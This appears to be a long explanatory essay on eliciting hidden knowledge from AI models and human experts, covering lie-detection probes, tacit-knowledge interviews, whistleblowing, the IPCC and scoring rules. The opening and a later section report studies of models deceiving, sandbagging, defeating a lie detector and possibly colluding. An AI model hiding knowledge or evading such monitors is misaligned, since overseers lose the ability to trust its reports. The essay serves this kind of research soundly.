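Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer. The method picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% for guessing. The direction also seems to affect which option the models choose. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made one model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is some evidence that the direction meets the standard of use.

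The test can also help show whether a model is hiding knowledge or has lost it. Developers sometimes train a model further to remove dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning, and want to be sure the model isn't just withholding it. When Dingeto trained a model to underperform, the method still found the right option 85% of the time. After unlearning, the method's success rate on questions about the removed subject fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The method can't distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it never had. Other researchers have also found that a little further training can bring back some "unlearned" knowledge.

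The method worked on a password-locked model too, with 93% success. This doesn't settle whether such models lie, since a model could recognise the right option and still write the wrong one automatically. It also doesn't solve the two-reporter problem, because people had supplied the right answer to every question used to find the direction, so those questions couldn't distinguish what is correct from what people consider correct.

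An auditor also needs a list of possible answers. For open questions, Dingeto built one from the model's own attempts, which worked for trivia but wouldn't help with an unknown goal. When Dingeto trained a model specifically to defeat the test, the model succeeded and kept its abilities. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training a model against a lie detector can make it either more honest or better at evading the detector.

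### When lies are rare

Researchers usually test lie detectors on sets in which lies are common, but most answers in everyday use are probably honest. Suppose a detector catches 82% of lies and clears 82% of honest answers, giving it the same balanced accuracy as the reasoning judge. A company runs it on 10,000 answers, of which 1% are lies.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 82 | 18 | 100 |
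| Honest answers | 1,782 | 8,118 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,864 | 8,136 | 10,000 |

Only 82 of the 1,864 alarms are right, or about 4.4%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *s* is the share of lies caught, *f* the share of honest answers wrongly flagged and *b* the share of answers that are lies. Here *f* is 18%. For half of the alarms to be right, it would have to fall to about 0.8%.

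A detector with a lower balanced accuracy can therefore be more useful for monitoring. One that caught 31% of lies but wrongly flagged only 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.65. It would raise 130 alarms, and 31 of them, or about 24%, would be correct. The company would have far fewer conversations to check, but the detector would miss 69 of the 100 lies.

An alarm is more likely to be correct in an audit that starts from a specific suspicion. If other evidence suggests an even chance that a model is lying about a particular goal, an alarm from the first detector raises that chance to 82%. Asking 50 more questions about the same goal would add less evidence than it seems to, because whatever caused the detector to err once, such as a role the model is playing, is likely to cause the same error again.

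## Finding what specialists know but leave out of documents

A specialist can leave something important out of a document without saying anything false, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't reveal it. How an official should look for it depends on why it is missing. The specialist may be unable to put it into words, may prefer not to say it, or may have included it before an editor or committee cut it.

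### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His paper *The Logic of Tacit Inference* gives the example that things at the edge of our vision help make an object look real, although we attend only to the object. Similarly, experts focused on a patient or a test result may never notice which clues they rely on.

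Nurses who care for premature babies have this kind of knowledge about necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease that can begin with any of several small changes. A list of these changes isn't much help because, according to *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), all of them are likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay anyway. Experienced nurses track the changes over time and notice when they start to form a pattern, a skill that nursing texts did little to teach.

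*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three surgeons left out when they taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. Researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps. On average, the surgeons omitted 71% of the knowledge steps, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

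In later interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after detailed questions. The study is very small, and the researchers built the list of steps from interviews with three other surgeons, using the same kind of interview they were testing. It still suggests that interviewing one expert isn't enough, since the surgeons left out about a third of the steps even after prompting.

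Experts may also fill gaps in their memory without realising it. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* warns that clinicians who can't recall how they make a decision may give learners an explanation based on faulty assumptions.

Manuals leave out some knowledge that is easy to state. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who looked towards the city centre and counted the floors visible below the fog. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be grounded until after lunch. The rule was valuable, but no formal procedure would have allowed it.

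### Interviewing about one real decision

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out how people make difficult judgments in their work. Its best-established interview, the critical decision method, examines a single event that the expert remembers.

An official who wants to know how experienced testers decide whether to trust an AI model's good result on a safety test would do better to ask a tester about the last time they distrusted one. Asking how testers judge results in general will probably produce the textbook answer. The official should read the available documents first, because an expert's time is too valuable to spend on definitions.

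The tester first tells the story from start to finish. The interviewer turns it into a timeline, reads it back and asks for corrections before starting the detailed questions. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, says an interviewer may spend up to two hours on one incident, asking what the expert noticed, how they interpreted it and what they did.

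For each point on the timeline, Hoffman's question sheets ask what information the expert used, where it came from, how the case compared with typical ones, and how the expert knew whether to trust any official guidance. The interviewer should also ask which options the expert rejected, and what a beginner would have missed. An invented example shows what the notes might look like:

| Day | What happened | What the tester noticed | What the tester decided against |
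|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The model refuses 98% of harmful requests | The refusals are almost identical | Reporting the score as it stands |
| Tuesday | The tester disguises 50 of the requests as office tasks, and the model refuses 72% | Most of the requests that got through mention a deadline | Blaming the drop on chance |
| Wednesday | The tester asks the company to delay the release | Nobody has tested requests with deadlines before | Approving the release with a warning |

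A final report might contain only the 98%, or both percentages. The third column shows what made the tester suspicious, which another tester would need to know. The last column shows how close the decision was.

A second expert should then check the account, because memory is unreliable. The interviewer can show another tester only the events, ask what they would look for and do at each point, and compare the answers before revealing what the first tester said. *Eliciting tacit knowledge* warns that people interviewed while watching recordings of themselves at work may censor what they recall or unintentionally invent a convincing story. Militello cites studies in which people described an incident the same way three and five months later, but a false story can be consistent too. She also cites a stronger check, in which independent nurses judged the findings from such interviews to be accurate,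 useful and specific.

If the real case is confidential, the interviewer can use a made-up one. In Militello's version, the expert works through a simulated incident and then answers the same kinds of questions. A simulation also lets several experts respond to identical events.

The method doesn't always need a specialist interviewer. Militello gave a six-hour workshop on simplified versions of it to 23 graduate students, who then interviewed firefighters and Navy technicians. Independent raters found that the students had obtained relevant and accurate information about how these people thought.

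It is harder to show that the results improve anyone's decisions. Militello helped a children's hospital study how doctors recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that often begins with vague symptoms. The team interviewed 14 doctors about 23 real cases and used the clues they described to build training simulations. The hospital still uses the simulations, and its teachers think trainees have improved. But when 18 doctors tried them, they recognised sepsis in only 19 of 54 attempts. The experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of the novices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 13.8. The study was therefore too small to show that experts do better than novices.

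Fischhoff (1983), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment*, suggests that many experts meet their subject one case at a time and may never have added the cases up. Interviewers should therefore ask for individual examples before an overall estimate, for instance when they want to know how often safety tests mislead people. Fischhoff also warns that people will offer opinions even on issues that don't exist, so interviewers should make it easy to say "I don't know".

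### Can an AI do the interviewing?

Two-hour interviews are expensive, and researchers have been trying to automate them for decades. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) dates the first programs that imitated human interviewers to the 1990s. Language models can now ask follow-up questions about what a person has just said.

Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Some of the answers included things that documents leave out. A microbiologist said that their bacteria had to reach particular colours before each step, and that people seldom write down how to recognise those colours. The interview revealed that this knowledge existed, but not how to tell the colours apart. A fact-checker admitted hiding their use of AI from colleagues.

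The interviews also show why self-reports need checking. About 65% of participants said that AI mainly helped them with their work rather than doing it for them, but only 47% of tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude use fit that description. The participants may have differed from the users in the records, or they may have described their own use of AI too flatteringly.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from the students. Two people rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale and found no clear difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. The human interviewers weren't experts, and the researchers discarded the AI's first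 four interviews because it malfunctioned.

Skilled human interviewers may still do better than AI. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an AI interviewer and had trained sociologists assess its transcripts. Fast Company Middle East reports that the sociologists considered it about as good as an average human expert, but that it never matched the best. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), some of the 66 respondents complained of generic or repetitive questions that didn't adapt to their situation. This is a serious weakness in interviews about tacit knowledge because the useful question often depends on an odd detail in the last answer.

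An AI interviewer may have an advantage when people are embarrassed. Some of Geiecke and Jaravel's participants said they felt less judged than they would have by a person. In a large hiring experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found that AI interviewers obtained more relevant information from job applicants than human recruiters did, and that 78% of applicants chose the AI when given the choice. But applicants want recruiters to know their strengths, whereas an employee with doubts about an AI company might not want to type them into a chatbot run by that company or a competitor. Guven and colleagues ran their model on their own computers, which at least avoids sending the transcripts to a company.

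The interview can also change the opinion it is meant to record. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people gave an AI richer answers about politics than they gave in ordinary surveys. But explaining their views seemed to make those views slightly more extreme.

Researchers can also use AI to study what experts do without asking them to explain it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a pupil made a maths mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. GPT-4o wrote guidance based on the differences. They compared this with guidance that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors, then asked people with no experience of maths tutoring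 to reply to new mistakes.

| Guidance given to the novices | How far they scored below the experts (10-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, using the experts' replies | −0.09 |

The novices with GPT-4o's guidance scored about as well as the experts, but GPT-4o also did the scoring. Compared with the guidance from the interviews, its guidance mainly made the replies more caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily have been chance. GPT-4o's guidance had separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and offering encouragement, while the interview guidance listed encouragement as one option among many. The result is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, but the approach is still promising wherever experts leave a record of their decisions, as AI testers do when they mark transcripts.

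### The engineers' estimates at NASA

An interview about clues and timelines won't help if specialists already know what they think but are afraid to say it. A well-documented example is the investigation of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

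Feynman's memoir, *What Do You Care What Other People Think?*, explains how he got some of the numbers. At a meeting with three engineers and their manager, he asked each to write down the chance that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail. Two engineers gave the equivalent of about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he eventually said 1 in 100,000.

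The engineers wrote their answers before they heard their manager's, so they couldn't simply agree with him. Under the "yes men" model, a boss who wants independent estimates should take the same precaution.

The shuttle's record supports the engineers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million. But the engineers at Feynman's meeting were talking only about engines, and the Challenger accident began with a rubber seal in a booster rocket.

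The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew about that seal and argued that it was too cold to fly safely. Their managers overruled them, and the commission found that the officials who made the final decision never learned of the objection. Somebody at the top had to ask the engineers directly. A promise of anonymity would not have solved that problem, because the engineers had already spoken up.

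### What staff at AI companies can say

People who work at AI companies may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention it, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or wasn't allowed to make any. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from these terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

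The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticising the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated.

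Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This suggests that signing openly seemed risky, though it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed with what they signed.

Some AI whistleblowers now have legal protection in California and the European Union. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. The EU has extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act.

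| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| In force | From January 1, 2026 | For AI Act breaches, from August 2, 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in general, including contractors and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
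| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company or the authorities, and in some circumstances the public |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The EU's AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

California's law partly addresses the letter's main complaint, because it doesn't require the danger to involve a breach of the law. But it protects only some employees, and not if they go to a journalist. The European rules cover more people but require a breach, and they would probably do little for someone employed in San Francisco.

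Neither law is designed to protect an opinion. Suppose a researcher privately thinks there is a 10% chance that the company's plans will end in disaster, but can't point to a broken rule or a specific danger. This may be exactly what an official wants to know, but the researcher would have little legal protection for saying it. The official could offer a confidential conversation, ask first whether any agreement limits what the researcher can discuss, and combine the answer with enough others that nobody can trace it to the researcher.

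Asking people who have left also makes sense, now that fewer of them are bound by such agreements. But some people leave because they are unusually worried, and those who stay may be unusually confident or have more to lose. An official who talks to only one group could end up too worried or not worried enough.

### The ice sheet that nobody could agree on

Sometimes experts will give an estimate but can't agree as a group on one to publish. This happened to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings scientists together to summarise climate research for governments.

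The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea levels by several metres. The IPCC wrote in its 2001 report that a substantial rise from this source was very unlikely during the 21st century. A year later, David Vaughan and John Spouge published estimates they had collected from a panel of specialists. The panel gave a 5% chance that, within 200 years, the ice sheet would be raising sea levels by at least 10 millimetres a year, or one metre a century.

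These two statements are consistent, since the IPCC used "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. But the panel's number is more useful to someone planning a sea wall or a nuclear power station.

By the time of the 2007 report, satellites had shown some glaciers speeding up in ways that existing models couldn't explain. The report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, leaving out any future acceleration in ice flow. It stated this omission openly and said it could not give a best estimate or an upper limit for the rise. Readers who looked only at the numbers could still easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case.

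Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer later interviewed IPCC authors and studied the drafts to find out what had happened. Their 2012 paper, *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, found that the estimate disappeared partly because the new observations had made the authors less certain. The way the IPCC had chosen the authors and divided them into writing groups also contributed, and neither cause required anyone to hide anything.

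Later reports put more of the missing risk back:

| IPCC report | Projected rise by about 2100 with very high emissions | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Future acceleration left out |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | Partly included; a collapse in parts of Antarctica might add several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | Included, with a warning that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out |

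The reports used different emissions scenarios, starting dates and definitions of the range, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The important change in 2021 was that the authors kept a range they had reasonable confidence in and described the more extreme possibility separately. They based that description partly on a 2019 study in which 22 specialists had given individual estimates. A committee can do the same whenever it fails to agree, by collecting each member's estimate before the discussion starts and printing the spread beside the agreed text. (How to ask for such probabilities is a subject in itself.)

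Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, with Keynyn Brysse, argued in 2013 that the ice sheet case was part of a pattern. They reviewed cases in which climate scientists had predicted too little change, and suggested that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a dramatic claim that proves wrong may damage their reputation more than a cautious one. Critics had also often accused climate scientists of exaggerating, which gave them another reason to be careful.

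There are good reasons not to treat this as a general rule. The 2007 IPCC report also made a large error in the other direction when it claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 older model projections of global temperature and found that 14 were consistent with what happened, after allowing for differences in emissions and other influences on the climate. The climate scientist Judith Curry has argued that the IPCC's search for consensus made its conclusions look more certain than they should have been.

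Caution about Antarctica may also have been partly right. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which collapsing ice cliffs could help Antarctica add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. Other researchers later questioned whether the cliffs would collapse so quickly, and DeConto and Pollard's own later estimates were lower. An official who assumed in 2016 that the most alarming estimate was the honest one would have been misled. Finding out what individual experts think is safer than guessing how far a committee has toned down their views.

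### Working out why something is missing

Suppose a report on AI risk says only that safety tests "have limitations", and an official suspects that its authors know more. The official could start by comparing drafts, because this takes none of the authors' time. The IPCC publishes its drafts with reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, though many organisations don't. If an early draft said that tests had missed dangerous behaviour in a third of cases and the final version doesn't, the comments may explain why. The reason may be a good one, such as an error in the figure.

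If the detail was never in a draft, the official can ask an author privately what the limitations are, without first suggesting an answer. An author who answers immediately already knew the limitations and could put them into words. The official can then ask whether the author would be happy to publish the answer under their own name. If so, the detail was probably left out because nobody had asked for it. If not, the author is holding something back, and the official can try to find out whether an employer, a contract or a colleague is the reason.

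An author who replies "You get a feel for it" may have tacit knowledge, or may just be avoiding the question. Asking about the last test result they distrusted helps tell the difference. An author with tacit knowledge can usually describe the case in detail, and often mentions clues they hadn't thought to list, while an evasive one is more likely to stay vague or say they can't discuss it.

A private answer may be less accurate than the printed one, because people check their facts more carefully when they write for publication and may exaggerate in conversation. When the two differ, the official should ask what would have to change before the author would print the private version. The answer can show whether the author needs more evidence, such as another six months of data, or is held back by an employer.

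## Asking experts for probabilities and rewarding candour

An expert who tells an official in private that a disaster is "unlikely" may be candid and still leave the official guessing, because the word could mean 2% or 30%. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed on a report that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind and discovered that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

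Numerical probabilities would have exposed the disagreement. They also let people compare forecasts with what happens, which makes it possible to reward experts for reporting what they believe.

### A penalty that is smallest for the truth

A proper scoring rule is a payment or penalty formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting their real probability. The best-known example is the Brier score:

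penalty = (*r* − *o*)²

Here *r* is the reported probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Some researchers add up the penalties for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) Suppose a forecaster really believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening:

| Report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
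| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event is, and the second is zero only if the report is honest (*r* = *p*).

Some formulas that seem reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty were the gap between *r* and *o*, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate. The boss in the "yes men" model also used a squared gap, but measured it from the boss's own estimate. The Brier score rewards honesty because it uses the squared gap from what actually happened.

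The reward for honesty is small, however. If the forecaster loses $1,000 times the penalty, someone who believes 70% but reports 90% loses an extra $40 on average. An expert whose employer would be furious about the 70% might accept that loss. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that people who advise policymakers usually have political beliefs and may try to influence the decision.

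Long delays weaken the reward further, since few people care much about a payment due in 2060. Catastrophes can destroy it. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. If the firm goes bankrupt, the employee won't get paid. Only the penalty if the firm survives matters, and that is *r*², where *r* is the reported probability, so the employee does best to report zero. An expert on global catastrophes has the same incentive to report zero.

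Officials don't have to check every forecast, though. If they want to know whether ten studies would hold up if repeated, they can collect forecasts on all ten, then repeat one study chosen at random and score the forecasts for it. The forecasters don't know which study will be chosen, so they have a reason to be honest about all ten.

### When knowing the rule makes people less honest

With the Brier score, a forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because at 50% the penalty is the same whatever happens. Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to prevent this. Under this rule, the reported probability affects the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report what they believe.

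Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh. The experimenters picked either a red urn or a blue one and told the students the probability that it was red. The students only had to report that probability back. A student who reported *q* had a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red, and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue. When the real probability of red was 80%, the options included these:

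| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. Students who learned nothing more about the rule gave false reports 21.7% of the time. Students who could also see their chances of winning for each report gave false reports 41.5% of the time, and these tended to lean towards 50%. When the real probability was not 50%, more than half of this group's reports were false. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports only to 32.5%.

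The table suggests why. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, but raises it in the unlucky case from 36% to 51%. Some students said they stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. Danz and colleagues found no sign that risk-averse students did this more than others.

The result suggests that organisers should tell experts, truthfully, that honest reports score best, and give the formula only to those who ask. Just one of the 60 students who hadn't seen the details asked for them. The evidence is limited, because the participants were students playing for $8 and repeating a number is easier than estimating a risk.

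Some researchers doubt that incentives make much difference. In the blog post *Elicitation from different perspectives*, Jessica describes a recurring argument in which economists distrust unpaid answers and behavioural researchers reply that changing the payments rarely changes the results much. Danz and colleagues cite several experiments in which proper scoring rules did better than no incentive, so the economists seem to have the better case, at least for questions with checkable answers.

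### Scoring people against each other

Many questions officials ask never get an answer. For example, if a government blocks the release of an AI model, nobody will find out what the model would have done. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses another person's report in place of the missing answer.

Suppose that 20% of AI models have a certain flaw. Testers suspect the flaw in 80% of the models that have it and in 10% of those that don't. Two testers examine the same model separately. A tester who suspects the flaw should think there is about a 57% chance that the other does too, and one who doesn't should put that chance at about 14%. The organiser converts each tester's report into one of these forecasts and uses the Brier score to compare it with the other tester's report. If the other tester is honest, someone who suspects the flaw expects a penalty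 of 0.25 for saying so and 0.43 for denying it.

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither tester can do better by changing strategy alone. But there is another equilibrium, in which both testers always report "no flaw", whatever they find. Their average penalty then falls from 0.15 to 0.02, so the organiser pays more and learns nothing from their reports.

Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game many times. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, and were less honest than workers who received a flat fee. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and honest reports took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. Still, specialists in a small field who meet at the same conferences could coordinate more easily than strangers online.

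The organiser also has to know all the probabilities in the example. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes that requirement by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, gives the score. For someone who chooses answer *k*, it is

ln(*x̄*<sub>*k*</sub> / *ȳ*<sub>*k*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x̄*<sub>*j*</sub> ln(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> / *x̄*<sub>*j*</sub>)

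where *x̄*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of people who chose answer *j*, *y*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share this person predicted, and *ȳ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. The part before the plus sign rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The sum rewards accurate predictions, and reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right.

If 30% of a panel say that a safety test is unreliable, and panellists predicted on average that 15% would, each expert who said "unreliable" scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The average prediction for "reliable" was 85%, so each of the 70% who said "reliable" scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. A minority can therefore score higher than a majority. Anyone who predicted a split of 15% to 85% would also lose 0.07 for the inaccurate prediction.

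The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks the test is unreliable will usually expect that view to be more common than others predict, and so expects to gain by stating it. For example, in Prelec's survey about American state capitals, about 67% of people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group had predicted that 77% would. The correct answer, "no", was more popular than predicted. People who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also knew that many others would get it wrong.

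Prelec's proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes an unlimited number of people who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, differ only in their private opinions, and care only about their score. A panel of 12 AI specialists from rival companies meets none of these conditions. Lehmann notes that people surveyed often start with very different beliefs, and that other researchers have found dishonest equilibria in which people score at least as well as in the honest one.

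Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for questions whose answers nobody can check and found the evidence "sparse and generally weak". He advised against using the methods in science, policy or business yet. Most of them are too complicated for researchers to explain to participants. In most tests of the truth serum, researchers simply told people that honest answers would earn the most.

Telling people that the scoring rewards honesty can have a large effect on its own. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they had been told that the scoring rewarded honesty. In a similar experiment by other researchers, the statement removed only part of the exaggeration. The statement is also questionable, because under the truth serum honesty is the best strategy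 only if the others are honest and Prelec's assumptions hold. An organiser who uses the Brier score can make the same promise with far fewer conditions.

### How agreement brings back the human simulator

The simplest scheme pays people when their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of two people who label the same picture for a reward. One recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, so writes "lynx". The answer is true but leaves out what only the expert knew. Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, show that paying for agreement can elicit the best answer based on what all the participants know, and know that they all know.

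The human simulator likewise reports what a less informed judge would conclude. A panel of AI specialists would give an official similar answers if their pay or reputation depended on staying close to the group. A specialist who had seen an unusual failure in a model would answer by predicting what colleagues who hadn't seen it would say.

More complicated formulas can't entirely avoid this. Waggoner and Chen prove that no scheme can make honesty the strictly best choice in every situation unless the organiser knows something about how the participants' information is related. They imagine one expert who can tell apart two situations that look identical to everyone else. The others give the same reports in both, so any given answer from the expert earns the same reward in both, and the payments give the expert no reason to report the difference.

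Rewarding people for matching someone else's answer can work when that person knows more. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to make forecasts. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. This group did about as well as a group scored on real outcomes, and both did better than people with no incentive for accuracy. But the superforecasters had themselves been scored on real outcomes, so the method still relied on those outcomes indirectly. For questions at the edge of a field, there may be nobody better informed to match.

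Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. A small model estimates the probability of one model's answer, then does so again after seeing another model's answer. The second model's score is the improvement:

ln P(answer *A* | answer *B*) − ln P(answer *A*)

They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then used these scores to train it to be truthful again. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the small model had only 135 million parameters. Asking the small model, or one with 7 billion parameters, to judge the answers directly worked less well.

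This is an encouraging result for supervising strong models with weak ones. The researchers used questions with known answers so that they could measure accuracy, and the deceptive models had either learned to deceive from examples or followed instructions to deceive. If every model had learned to say what people would believe, their answers would predict each other very well, and the scoring would not discourage this. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a model that deceives alone and leave collusion between models as an open problem.

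### A procedure for a panel

Since nobody has a payment formula that guarantees candour, organisers of expert panels also rely on careful procedure. Researchers call this structured expert judgement. Versions differ, but a sensible one goes like this:

1. Define the quantity so precisely that nobody could later argue about the answer. "How much will AI help criminals?" is too vague. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest test task that an imaginary AI model could solve. They then asked for the probability that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware.
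2. Train the experts on practice questions and show them how often the right answer falls outside their ranges.
3. Ask each expert separately for a range as well as a best guess. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Asking for the range first keeps the best guess from narrowing it.
4. Test the experts on questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will.
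5. Show the experts one another's estimates and reasons, and let them discuss the differences. They are looking for evidence they have missed and for words they have understood differently, and don't need to agree.
6. Let each expert revise their estimates in private, then combine the results.

Much of this comes from the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe and test in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Private revision matters because a senior colleague may dominate the discussion. It lets experts change their minds, or refuse to, without anyone watching. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts the protocol to AI and adds a written reason for every estimate.

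Asking experts for probabilities takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of a ransomware model with ten risk factors, each estimated for five levels of AI ability. Every expert had to provide 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and completing at least two rounds took weeks or months.

### Cooke's method

The organiser still has to combine the estimates. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to give more weight to experts who do well on the test questions. For every question, each expert states three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, the truth should fall in the four intervals about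 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the mismatch as

2*N* Σ *s*<sub>*k*</sub> ln(*s*<sub>*k*</sub> / *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s*<sub>*k*</sub> the share of answers that fell in interval *k*, and *p*<sub>*k*</sub> the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving their width. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here is an invented panel with 20 test questions:

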